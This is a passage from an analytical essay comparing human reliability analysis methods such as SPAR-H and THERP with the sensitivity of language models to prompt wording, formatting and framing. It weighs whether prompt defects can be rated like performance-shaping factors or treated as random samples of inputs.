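Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to change a procedure's rating from nominal only if the procedure significantly affects the chance of failure in the event under study. A badly formatted procedure that the crew knows by heart therefore keeps a multiplier of 1. This makes sense, but the analyst has to decide whether wording matters before the method gives a figure for how much.

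### Where the multipliers came from

SPAR-H took most of its figures from an older method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). Swain and Guttmann (1980) published THERP as a draft in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final version followed in 1983. Many of THERP's probabilities are their expert judgement, informed by what data they had.

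THERP's main table on written procedures deals with length and check-offs, the boxes or spaces that an operator ticks after each step. The final version puts the probability of omitting one step at:

| Use of the procedure | Up to 10 steps | More than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| With check-offs, correctly used | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Without check-offs, or with check-offs wrongly used | 0.003 | 0.01 |

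If a procedure exists but the operator doesn't use it, the chance of omitting a step is 0.05. Check-offs cut omissions to about a third, but only when operators use them as intended, reading one step, performing it and then ticking it off. THERP puts the chance that an operator fails to do this at 0.5.

Boring and Blackman match each SPAR-H level to an entry in this table. "Available but poor" corresponds to 0.003, three times the nominal 0.001, and "incomplete" corresponds to 0.01, ten times the nominal value. SPAR-H's multipliers for these levels are 5 and 20, both higher than the ratios they are supposedly based on.

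The entries also describe different things. In THERP, 0.003 is the error rate for a good but long procedure with check-offs. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the definitions differ slightly, but nothing in the THERP entry concerns ambiguity or bad formatting. The multiplier of 5 is best understood as an expert's estimate set near an existing number, not as a measurement of the effect of poor wording.

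In the 1995 version of SPAR-H, having no procedure multiplied the error rate by 10, although the THERP entry cited for it gave only a factor of 2. By 2005 this multiplier, the highest for procedures, was 50, matched to the 0.05 error probability for operators who ignore a procedure they have. The developers added an "incomplete" category that year to fill the gap between 5 and 50. The 0.5 multiplier for the best procedures has no direct link to THERP or to any data, because THERP didn't cover conditions that improve performance.

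### Error data from nuclear plants

The NRC has since gathered human error data from many sources in a collection called IDHEAS-DATA. It lists error rates from 2 to 20 times the nominal rate, depending on the defect in the procedure. SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 falls within this range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible multiplier.

Many of the entries come from Preischl and Hellmich, who counted errors in German nuclear power plants and estimated how often workers had performed each task. The table lists the entries most closely related to wording and layout.

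| Condition | Error | Errors / attempts | Listed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long list with check-offs | Worker omits an item | 2 / 651 | 0.0033 |
| Long procedure without check-offs | Operator omits a control action | 1 / 350 | 0.0034 |
| Ambiguous written description | Worker activates only one of two measuring channels | 1 / 40 | 0.029 |
| Ambiguous spoken instruction | Worker opens a valve too early | 1 / 490 | 0.0024 |
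| Imprecise written procedure | Worker performs a forbidden switching operation | 1 / 148 | 0.0080 |
| Written procedure | Worker puts a part back in the wrong position | 1 / 888 | 0.0013 |
| No written procedure | Worker puts a part back in the wrong position | 1 / 36 | 0.033 |

The listed rates are slightly higher than errors divided by attempts, apparently because they come from a statistical method for very small counts. The same method gives a task with no errors in 2,010 attempts a rate of about one in 9,000.

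Almost every row is based on a single error. One failure in 40 attempts is consistent with a true rate from about 0.06% to 13%. The NRC gives a rate of 0.27% for omitting a step in a long procedure with check-offs. The error rate for the ambiguous written description is about 11 times as high, but the data would also fit a factor of 5 or no effect. The workers were also under moderately high stress and seldom performed the task.

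The check-off data are also limited, because the two rows involve different tasks and only three errors in total. The observed error rate for a long list with check-offs was 0.0033, close to THERP's 0.003. Without check-offs, the observed rate was 0.0034, compared with THERP's prediction of 0.01, so check-offs appear to have made no difference.

Missing procedures look worse, with an error rate about 25 times as high for the reassembled parts. But the NRC warns that workers rarely performed the tasks that lacked procedures, and it attributes the high error rates mainly to unfamiliarity. This makes the effect of the missing text hard to isolate.

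#### When a bad procedure matters

Other entries suggest that the harm from a poor procedure depends heavily on the situation. In one dataset, operators worked simple controls while a reactor was shut down or at low power. When the workload was good, their error rate per step was 0.0000453 with good procedures and 0.00353 with poor ones, a factor of 78. When the workload was poor, the rates were nearly the same, at 0.0000156 and 0.0000158.

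Oddly, a poor workload goes with fewer errors, and one of the figures may be a misprint. The source also does not define "good" and "poor" procedures. If the figures are right, though, no single multiplier could represent both conditions.

A similar contrast appeared in an experiment with computerized procedures. Eight pairs of licensed operators handled simulated accidents, sometimes with procedures on paper and sometimes on a computer. When the simulated plant lost cooling water through a leak, the NRC lists 18.75 errors with paper and 4 with the computer. When a tube burst in a steam generator, the figures were 13 and 12.75. The report on the experiment contains no explanation for why the computer helped so much more in the first accident. Moving a procedure to a computer can also change more than the layout, since some systems keep the operator's place or carry out steps automatically.

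Poor procedures often coincide with other problems, such as stress or lack of time, so it matters how the effects combine. SPAR-H multiplies them. One review covered in IDHEAS-DATA used results from 31 papers and found that multiplying typically overestimated the combined effect, while adding came close to it. An analysis of 23 further data points gave the same result. If a poor procedure alone multiplies the error rate by 5 and high stress alone multiplies it by 2, multiplying the effects gives 10 times the baseline rate. Adding the two increases, 4 and 1, to the baseline of 1 gives 6 times.

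Boring and Blackman caution that the factors may not be independent and may not multiply in reality. For most pairs of factors, multiplying errs on the safe side, but the error grows as the analyst adds more factors.

Operators can also compensate for errors in written procedures. In one German plant, the procedure for testing the emergency feedwater system listed the control actions in the wrong order. The operators performed the test often and could work out the right order from their own knowledge. They got the order wrong once in about 1,200 tests.

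## Where the comparison with people holds and where it fails

Since wording sways people too, a risk analyst might hope to treat a model's prompt like an operator's written procedure and reuse the human figures. The argument against this is that prompt sensitivity has only weak human analogues. It rests on five premises:

1. People respond to what a wording suggests, while models also respond to marks that carry no meaning.
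2. Effects on people have a predictable direction, while effects on models often don't.
3. An effect found in one group of people usually recurs in another, while a format that helps one model may hurt the next.
4. People notice an odd instruction and ask about it.
5. Two operators differ from each other, while two copies of one model share the same weakness.

The first and last points hold up best, though some current models show much less of the weakness described in the first. The second and third are partly right, and the fourth has hardly been tested. The argument also leaves out that people and models are both easiest to sway when they are unsure.

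### Marks that carry no meaning

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues rewrote questions from an American opinion survey in five ways that sway people, such as reversing the order of the answer options or removing the middle of a scale. They also misspelled words in three ways that should not sway people. The most severe shuffled all the letters of a word except the first and last. Nine models, all based on Llama 2 or GPT-3.5, answered each version 50 times.

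No model matched the human pattern on all five changes, and some answers moved in the opposite direction. Every model also gave significantly different answers to misspelled questions. Extra training on human ratings made the Llama 2 models less like people in this respect. It reduced their response to the changes that sway people. In 23 of the 29 cases where misspelling affected a model both before and after this training, the effect was larger afterwards.

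However, the study tested no people. Its assumption that misspellings don't change people's answers comes from research on how readers recognise scrambled words, which is not quite the same as how they answer misspelled questions.

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, filled this gap by giving the same altered instructions to people and to five open models. The tasks were rating how offensive a text was and naming the emotion in it. Each person saw only one version of the instructions for a task. The table shows how far answers to the altered instructions differed from answers to the original, where 0 means no difference.

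| Change | Task | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different conjunction | Offensiveness | 0.31 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Labels in reverse order | Offensiveness | 0.32 | 0.18–0.48 |
| Typo in a label | Offensiveness | 0.29 | 0.09–0.51 |
| Synonyms for the labels | Emotion | 0.44 | 0.35–0.48 |

Most of the 0.3 score that makes people look more sensitive than models is probably due to chance. Only ten people labelled each text under each instruction, compared with 100 runs of each model, and small groups differ even when they read the same thing. Changing a conjunction scored 0.31 for people, though it can hardly have affected anyone. Compared with that baseline, the reversed labels and the typo had no visible effect on people, but the synonyms did. All three changes affected the models, though unevenly. The typo, for example, scored 0.51 for Falcon3-7B and 0.09 for Llama-3.3-70B.

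Other studies report similar effects in models. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that results from a prompt with rearranged clauses differed by 8 to 28 percentage points from those of other prompts with the same meaning. Swapping in synonyms changed the results by only 3 points, which could be chance.

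Layout affects people too. *Annotation Sensitivity* randomly assigned people to five versions of a form for labelling hate speech, and the form's design affected their labels. The survey and test experiments in the previous section also found that an option's position in a list affects people's answers. And some newer models are unaffected by changes that used to matter, as GPT-6.1 Sol was by option order.

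The premise is therefore true of many models, but they differ from people in degree, not in kind, and the difference is smaller in the best models of 2026 than it was in 2023.

### Framing works on models too

The premise also implies that people respond to what a wording suggests, and models do too. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, tested this for *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) by sending 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models. The prompts covered ten investment scenarios and presented the same financial information in either a positive or a negative light. One scenario described the same client figures as 77% retention or 23% churn, according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026). This closely resembles the use of survival and death rates in the lung cancer experiment.

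The framing changed the models' evaluations, most strongly and consistently for client retention and for drawdown, the fall in an investment's value from its peak. Adding an explanation of framing bias to the prompt did little to reduce the effect. Having a person rewrite the prompt to give both the positive and the negative view worked best. Using a separate model to detect and rewrite slanted prompts also helped in most tests.

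The successful remedies change the prompt, so they don't show that the model itself became harder to sway. Because the study tested no human investors, it can't show whether analysts would have been swayed more or less than the models. An investment score also has no correct value, so the shifts are not error rates.

Models from other companies show similar effects. Auburn University's *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (2026) tested 48 models on 25 investment questions and found framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring (the influence of a number mentioned earlier). One of the researchers says this is unsurprising because the models learned from human writing.

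Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave people and models the same dilemmas. Both tended to prefer inaction to action, but the models' preference was stronger. A model can therefore show a human-like effect of a different size, so an analyst can't assume that the size measured in people applies to the model.

### Which way the effect goes

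People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a bias called acquiescence. If models had a similar bias, an analyst could at least predict the direction in which a question's wording would shift their answers.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on legal texts. The same question could be worded as, for example, "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concluded that in English the models leaned towards "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing, but found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

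Braun's counts for English don't support that conclusion very well. A model with a settled view of a clause says "yes" to one of the two questions and "no" to the other, so its two "yes" rates should add up to 100%. A model that leans towards "no" would have a lower total. These are the rates, worked out from the counts:

| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
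| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

Four of the five models leaned towards "yes", as people do, and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. Braun used a different baseline, comparing the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of times the model called a clause void when offered "valid" or "void". But "no, I don't disagree" means that the clause is valid, so these two numbers should not match.

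The counts give some evidence that the models lean towards "no". They judged fewer clauses valid when asked "Is this clause valid?" than when asked to choose between "valid" and "void". But "valid" always came first in the second question, so the difference could also reflect a preference for the first option.

When given moral dilemmas, language models showed a bias that people do not. Cheung and colleagues found that every model they tested except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the question was rephrased so that "no" meant the opposite choice.

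Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the possible causes in ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 1.35 million answers. Take a dilemma about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Huang asked either "do you approve?" or "do you oppose?", and printed either "yes" or "no" first. The contrast between the two questions is:

P(model accepts the sacrifice | "approve") − P(model accepts the sacrifice | "oppose")

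This contrast is 0 for a consistent model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, it averaged −0.91 over 18 dilemmas when "yes" came first, meaning the model answered "no" to nearly everything. Huang's figures imply a contrast of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average of the two, −0.70, measures the bias toward the word "no". Half the difference between them, −0.21, measures the bias toward whichever option came last.

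Other models had different biases. Sonnet 5 favoured the word "yes". Both of Google's models favoured the option printed first, and the Claude models with a sizeable position effect favoured the one printed last. These patterns could reverse when Huang changed the answer labels.

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no contrast in the yes-or-no test, but it had a bias that this test can't detect. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, Luna still preferred the answer that affirmed the question, by 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1. This preference looks much like human acquiescence.

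Huang reports at least one lean in every model at every reasoning setting. The study measured about ten leans each time, so an unbiased model would often show one by chance, but chance can't explain leans as large as −0.70 and 0.42.

Some changes to a prompt have a predictable effect on models. Typos and other damage to words lowered the accuracy of all eight models in Brittlebench. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that prompts push models in meaningful directions. For example, a prompt that stresses contradictions should make a model report more of them. But such a prompt also adds an instruction about what to look for, so it changes more than the wording of the task.

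People aren't always predictable either. Survey researchers can predict which way most people will lean when they see a printed list, but Cizek couldn't predict which medical exam questions would become harder when the options were reordered. The premise is based on comparing the most regular human effects with the least regular effects on models. It is right about answer words and option order in opinion questions, where people have known habits and models differ. The contrast is much weaker on questions with a correct answer, which matter more for error rates.

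### Unsure people and unsure models

People who are confident of their opinions are harder to sway. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models by measuring how evenly a model's 50 answers were divided between the options. In seven of the nine models, the evenness of the split had no relation to how much a rewording changed the answers.

Newer studies do find that wording matters more when a model has no clear preference. In Huang's experiment, the two forms of a question gave the same result on dilemmas where the model had a clear preference, and different results on those where it was nearly undecided. This is partly because a probability close to 0 or 1 has little room to move, but that is also true for people.

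*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared texts that three human coders had all labelled the same way with texts on which at least one had disagreed. Changing the prompt generally altered a model's labels more often on the disputed texts, although the strength and direction of this relationship varied between models.

If this holds more widely, much prompt sensitivity occurs on items that people also find ambiguous. An analyst could then use disagreement among human experts as a rough warning of where wording will matter. This warning would miss questions that are clear to every expert but where a typo still changes the model's answer.

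### From one group or model to the next

The human side of this premise is well supported, since framing effects recurred in later samples, and in doctors as well as patients. The size of these effects varies a lot, but a reversal in the next group of people would be surprising.

Reversals are common in models, as Sclar and colleagues found for layouts. Successive models from the same company can also differ, as when word choice pulled Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 in opposite directions.

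The kinds of prompt change that matter most are similar across models. Li, Papay and Klinger ranked the changes by how much they affected each model, and the rankings for different models were positively correlated on every task. Renaming the labels had a large effect on all the models, and swapping a conjunction had almost none. A tester can therefore learn from one model which changes to try on the next, but not which version of the prompt will work best. The premise that prompt effects don't carry over between models is correct for particular formats but goes too far as a claim about prompt sensitivity in general.

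### Odd instructions

In 2021, Webson and Pavlick made an early attempt to show that models don't read instructions as people do. They tested whether models could tell if the second sentence in a pair followed from the first. Some prompts described this task, while others contained an irrelevant sentence or a misleading instruction, such as to judge whether the text was positive. The models did about equally well with all of them, which Webson and Pavlick took as a sign that the models weren't really using the instructions. They assumed, without testing it, that people would do badly without a proper instruction.

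Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found it half wrong. When the instruction was irrelevant, people ignored it and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, just as the models did. When a remark about Middle English grammar replaced the instruction, people scored 79% and four models scored between 67% and 83%.

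People and most of the models responded differently to misleading instructions. People did the task they were given, while the older models often kept judging whether one sentence followed from the other. GPT-4 behaved more like people, although its results varied a lot between instructions.

People may reinterpret an instruction that seems wrong. In a small pilot, some students had to say whether sentences were grammatical, and all of the sentences were. One student began to doubt the instruction and decided that "grammar" might also cover whether the sentence was true according to the text. The student reported these doubts only in a questionnaire afterwards.

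So people do notice odd instructions, but they don't always ask about them. The students had no chance to ask during the task. An operator in a control room usually can ask, and may also work around a faulty procedure, as the German feedwater crews did. But other workers in German plants followed an ambiguous instruction and got it wrong.

These experiments required a fixed answer, so they can't show whether a model would ask, and they tested models that are now old. The form of the answer may matter a good deal, because a prompt that demands "yes" or "no" rules out an undecided reply, which a system could pass on to a person. When Huang let models reply in their own words, 1–2% of the replies contained no clear decision.

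Even if people were much better than models at questioning instructions, which is plausible when the instructions are wrong or confusing, this would protect against only some prompts. An instruction to open the wrong valve looks odd to an expert, but nobody would think to ask about a stray space or a different separator. Most prompt sensitivity involves harmless-looking changes like these.

### Two operators and two copies

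Two people can read the same instruction differently. In the pilot by Webson and colleagues, some students took their instructions literally, others read them more loosely, and some changed their reading as they went along. A second operator who checks the first may therefore catch a misreading.

Two copies of a model compute the same probabilities for the same prompt, so a wording that makes the wrong answer highly probable does so in every copy, although random draws can still make their answers differ. GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to affirm the question appeared with all five sets of labels and at all three reasoning settings that Huang tried, so running the model again would not remove the problem.

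Human operators' errors are not fully independent, because operators share training and procedures, and framing effects by definition push many people in the same direction. But their errors are still more independent than those of copies of a model, because people bring different knowledge and habits to the same text.

Designers can make copies of a model differ by giving each one a different prompt. Researchers at Columbia Business School found that combining the results of differently worded prompts can cancel out bias in GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. This works for biases whose direction depends on the wording, such as a preference for the first option. Luna tends to affirm the question whatever the order of the options, so shuffling them would leave every copy with the same bias.

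## The case for treating prompt wording as a performance-shaping factor

A risk analyst who rates a written procedure as poor and multiplies the error rate by 5 has usually not watched anyone use that procedure. The 5 comes from other tasks and other people, and the analyst assumes that it carries over. Treating prompt wording as a performance-shaping factor (PSF) means making the same assumption about language models. It is reasonable only if the wording meets four conditions:

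1. Analysts can recognise good and bad versions before anyone runs the task, and different analysts give a version the same rating.
2. The direction is stable, so a version rated as bad raises the error rate wherever it occurs.
3. The size is roughly constant, so a multiplier measured on one set of tasks is about right for the next.
4. The effect transfers to similar performers, such as another licensed crew or another language model.

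An analyst may still be able to use a wording effect that varies in size by giving the multiplier a wide range. Variation in direction is worse, because the analyst may raise the estimated error rate for a wording that actually lowers it.

### Why prompts might qualify

Prompts, like procedures, are written instructions that can leave out a step, allow two readings or contain a misprint. People can find many of these defects by reading. Before running experiments, Sadrieh went through a public collection of prompt templates and removed those that nobody could answer without extra context. One asked what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for. The expected answer was "other location", a category the prompt never mentioned. Sadrieh points out that such a template penalises every model, however capable, so its effect should transfer across models.

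Ratings also help designers. An error rate of 8% shows that there is a problem, while a rating such as "does not list the allowed answers" also shows what to change. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews with eight developers of HRA methods for the NRC, many of whom wanted to put less weight on the numbers and use their methods to understand what makes errors likely. The name of one of the methods, HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), includes reducing error as an aim.

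### The closest existing proposals

Nobody seems to have published a PSF method for language models or their prompts. The nearest work is on driverless cars. *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) looks for counterparts in a driving system to the factors that HRA applies to operators. Attention becomes the way the system allocates its computing resources, and fatigue becomes unreliable sensors or a shortage of memory or energy. Experience becomes "system maturity", which covers the system's data, test results and the conditions it is certified for. The mapping is qualitative and has no multipliers.

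Other work on HRA and AI mostly concerns mistakes made by people. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes) discusses how to estimate human reliability when AI changes people's tasks. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a blog post by the consultancy Human Reliability, lists "AI-specific" factors, such as how often the system needs someone to step in, but these describe the person's situation, not the model's prompt. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) considers language models as assistants to the analyst.

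*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the reliability of the models themselves, but it builds on software engineering instead of HRA. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next *n* tasks without failure, when the tasks follow an expected pattern of use.

### A rating scale for prompts

A scale for prompts could start from SPAR-H's levels for procedures, but it should separate defects that SPAR-H combines. Here is a sketch, which nobody has tested:

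| Feature | Nominal | Minor defect | Major defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The prompt contains everything needed for the answer | The reader has to infer a needed fact | A needed fact, such as the list of valves, is missing |
| Clarity | Only one reading is plausible | A second reading is possible but strained | Experts disagree about what the prompt asks |
| Damaged words | None | Typos that a reader corrects at a glance | Damage to a number, a name or a word such as "not" |
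| Answer form | The prompt states it | Only the examples show it | Two parts of the prompt demand different forms |

Wrong information is not on the scale, and the analyst should enter it in the fault tree as a separate failure.

Setting the multipliers would take an experiment along these lines:

1. Collect tasks with known answers that resemble the planned use, and write a nominal prompt for each.
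2. Make further versions with one defect each, and some with two.
3. Have two people rate all the versions without seeing any results, and drop features on which they often disagree.
4. Run every version on several models, and divide the error rate with each defect by the nominal error rate.
5. Check the multipliers on new tasks and on a model that played no part in the estimates.

Measuring how much a wording defect multiplies the error rate takes many tasks. Suppose the nominal error rate is 2% and a defect doubles it. With 1,000 tasks per version, a tester would expect about 20 errors without the defect and 40 with it, and the 95% interval for the multiplier would run from about 1.2 to 3.4. With 10,000 tasks per version, the interval would narrow to about 1.7 to 2.4, which is more precise than human error data usually allow.

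#### Combining the ratings

The scale also needs a rule for prompts with several defects. The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, uses a formula that Baweja and colleagues set out as follows:

HEP = [1 − (1 − *b*₁)(1 − *b*₂)…] × [1 + (*w*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ − 1) + …] ÷ *R*

The *b* terms are base error probabilities, which come from three conditions: how available and reliable the information is, how complex the task is and how familiar the situation is. Each *w* weights one of up to 17 other factors, and *R* allows for the chance that someone recovers from the error.

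Suppose a valve prompt has a base error probability of 0.02, and we invent weights of 1.5 for typos and 4 for ambiguity. With no chance of recovery (*R* = 1), the formula gives an error probability of 0.02 × (1 + 0.5 + 3) = 0.09. SPAR-H would multiply the weights and get 0.02 × 1.5 × 4 = 0.12.

HEART has a rule for reducing the multiplier when a defect is present only some of the time. If *p* is the share of the effect that the analyst thinks applies, the multiplier becomes (multiplier − 1) × *p* + 1. With typos in 30% of the messages, a multiplier of 1.5 becomes 1.15.

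When there are too few data to estimate a separate multiplier for each factor, SLIM (success likelihood index methodology) can be used instead. Experts rate each task on every factor and weight the factors by importance, and the weighted sum is an index of how likely success is. SLIM assumes that the logarithm of the error probability is linear in the index, so two tasks with known error rates determine the line. If prompts with indices of 0.8 and 0.4 have error rates of 0.001 and 0.1, the predicted error rate for a prompt with an index of 0.6 is 0.01. But a line can be drawn through any two points, so a tester would need to measure more prompts to find out whether the ratings predict error rates.

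### The best format differs between models

Formatting is where the PSF approach runs into trouble. Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of formats on one model, then checked how often the better format was also better on a second model:

| Models | Pairs with the same winner |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B | 57.5% |
| LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B | 55.9% |
| Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct | 61.1% |

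Chance would give 50%. These figures correspond to a Kendall's tau of only about 0.12 to 0.22, where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. Even Falcon-7B and its instruction-trained version barely agreed. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since two formats with nearly equal accuracy can swap places by chance. But noise can't explain all of it, because many of the reversals between models described earlier were statistically significant.

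Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) similarly found in *Mind Your Format* that the best templates did not carry over from one model to another, even within the same family. Sclar and colleagues tested models from 2022–23. Formatting may affect the best current models much less, in which case there is less need for a multiplier.

A multiplier averaged across models can be wrong for each of them. For example, if a new format raised model A's error rate from 10% to 30% and lowered model B's from 10% to 5%, the multipliers would be 3 and 0.5, which average 1.75. An analyst who applied this average to both models would predict an error rate of 17.5%, which is little more than half the true rate for A and three and a half times that for B.

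Analysts could give each model its own multiplier, but this saves work only if the multiplier carries over from tasks that are easy to test to tasks that are not. Otherwise, to find A's multiplier, a tester has to measure A's error rate with the new format, and that rate, 30%, is already the number the analyst wanted.

"Similar performers" also means something different for language models than for people. Correa-Jullian and colleagues expect no individual variation within a fleet of driverless cars, and copies of a language model are alike in the same way. A multiplier for people may be only roughly right for any one operator, but a multiplier for a model applies equally to every copy of it. It may not apply to a different model, because wording that raises one model's error rate may lower another's.

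#### Visible features that predict little

Formatting easily meets half of the first condition, since anyone can see whether a label is in capitals. It is harder to know which version to rate as bad. Sclar and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B on 31 tasks, with 500 random formats for each, and grouped the results by one feature at a time. The choice of separator made a clear difference on 22% of tasks, and the numbering style on 10%. Capitalization, the spacing before option labels and the brackets around them made no clear difference on any task.

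Small edits still affected accuracy in combination with the rest of the format. About 24% of single edits moved accuracy by at least 5 points when scoring required the exact answer, and 11% did when scoring compared probabilities. Rating one feature at a time would miss most of this effect.

### One multiplier for many items

A multiplier may also fail within a single model. Sadrieh's interaction fraction, the part of an item's variation that the average scores of the best and worst prompts miss, averaged 54% but differed widely between datasets and models:

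| Dataset | What it tests | Range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 51–93% |
| COPA | Cause and effect | 26–80% |
| HellaSwag | How a passage continues | 7–21% |

A "bad template" rating would be useful on HellaSwag, but no single multiplier can represent the results on WiC, where the best and worst templates mostly differed from item to item.

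For an average error rate, however, the 54% makes the problem look worse than it is. Suppose a poor prompt triples a model's error rate from 10% to 30%, and the errors fall on items at random. A PSF multiplier of 3 describes this exactly. The model gets 27% of items right only with the good prompt (0.9 × 0.3) and 7% right only with the poor one (0.1 × 0.7). The average gap within an item is therefore 34 points, while the gap between the two prompts' averages is 20. Sadrieh's formula still gives an interaction fraction of 1 − 20/34, or 41%, because it also counts differences in which items fail, whereas a PSF predicts only how many attempts fail.

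The objection is stronger for one specified task, such as the valve decision. If the same few alarm messages recur, the analyst needs to know how the prompt performs on those messages, and an average over other items predicts that poorly.

### Adding or multiplying

Typos look like a better candidate than formatting, since damaged words lower every model's score in Brittlebench by a similar number of points. But the same loss in points multiplies a low error rate by more than a high one. Losing 8 points doubles an error rate of 8% but multiplies an error rate of 40% by only 1.2.

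If typos work this way, the analyst should add a fixed amount to the error rate instead of multiplying it. But a fixed addition is doubtful at the low error rates that matter most in safety work. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts may be doing something so easy that a typo hardly matters, yet adding 8 percentage points would raise its error rate from 0.1% to 8.1%. Benchmarks on which models often fail can't show whether typos add the same amount when errors are this rare.

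### Human factors interact too

A defender of the PSF approach can reply that human factors don't meet the four conditions either. Groth observed that the factors in almost every set depend on one another, yet few HRA methods offer a way to account for this dependence. All but one of the developers Baweja and colleagues interviewed believed factors are interrelated. Most methods nevertheless treat them as independent, because nobody has a clear way to model the relationships.

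The developers had no strong mathematical reason for multiplying the effects and generally attributed the choice to historical convention. The experiments in the review mostly support adding them instead, as do the studies in IDHEAS-DATA. But even IDHEAS-ECA's formula, which adds its weights, can give impossible results. In a simulation, about 1% to nearly 50% of scenarios had error probabilities above 1, depending on the type of mental failure.

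The weights are also uncertain. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, studied a simplified version of the formula using 21 rows of artificial data built to resemble the NRC's collection. They began by treating all values between 1 and 5 as equally likely for each weight, then updated the weights using Bayes' rule. Weights with no data stayed as uncertain as they began. In three example cases, the 95th percentile of the error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th. They put the ratio at 5 to 10 for conditions with fewer than three data entries. These figures are rough indications until the same analysis covers the real data.

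If analysts can accept a tenfold range of uncertainty for people, they could accept one for prompts. But this argument covers only uncertainty about the size of an effect, not about whether it raises or lowers the error probability. Radziszewski and Sakurahara use weights between 1 and 5, which assumes from the start that a bad condition never lowers the error probability. Model B's multiplier of 0.5 would fall outside the 1-to-5 range however much data they collected.

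Rough multipliers are also easier to justify for people than for language models. Analysts can't put an operator through the same accident 10,000 times, but they can often test a language model on the same scenario that many times.

### Which changes qualify

The table sorts the main kinds of change by the four conditions. The entries for missing information and ambiguity are judgements, because few experiments have measured how much either raises error rates.

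| Change | Can a reader rate it in advance? | Stable direction? | Constant size? | Transfers between models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Yes | Yes, harmful | Unknown | Probably |
| Ambiguity | Mostly | Probably harmful | Unknown | Probably |
| Typos and damaged words | Yes | Harmful on average | Roughly in points, not as a multiplier | The direction does |
| Quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | Yes | Mostly harmful | No | The size does not |
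| Clear paraphrases | No | No | Usually small on average | Unknown |
| Separators, spacing and capitals | No, though the change is visible | No | No | Barely |
| Order of options or examples | No, though the change is visible | No | No | Often not |

Missing information and serious ambiguity fit the PSF approach best, but they usually change the task, so they mostly fall outside prompt sensitivity as defined here. Among changes that leave the task the same, only damaged words come close to qualifying as a PSF.

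The defects that people can rate are also easy to repair. A designer who notices that the list of valves is missing will add it, and typos in a fixed prompt take a few minutes to correct. After that, a rating is useful mainly for text that arrives while the system is running, such as a message a technician types in a hurry during an alarm.

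## The case for treating prompt variants as a random sample of inputs

Treating prompt variants as a random sample suits changes such as separators and spacing, whose effects follow no known rule. This approach doesn't require anyone to rate the prompts, but the analyst has to make an assumption about the population the variants come from.

### Fixed and random effects

Suppose a company has written two prompts and wants to know which works better. Statisticians would treat the prompts as a fixed effect, because the question concerns only those two. If the company wants to know how the model will do with prompts that people have yet to write, the two prompts are a random effect that matter only as a sample of all such prompts. Even with the same data, the answer about unwritten prompts is less certain, because a different pair could have given a different result.

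Treating evidence about particular test materials as evidence about a whole category is an old mistake in psychology. Suppose 1,000 operators follow a clear procedure, another 1,000 follow an ambiguous one, and the ambiguous one leads to more errors. That is strong evidence about those two documents but weak evidence about ambiguous procedures in general, because the experiment included only one, which may have been bad for other reasons. The experiment would need more procedures, not more operators, to support the general claim. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, use psychology's name for this mistake, the "fixed-effect fallacy". They argue that researchers make a similar error when they run each prompt once and take the output as typical. A benchmark score from a single prompt is likewise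 weak evidence of how the model would score with other wordings.

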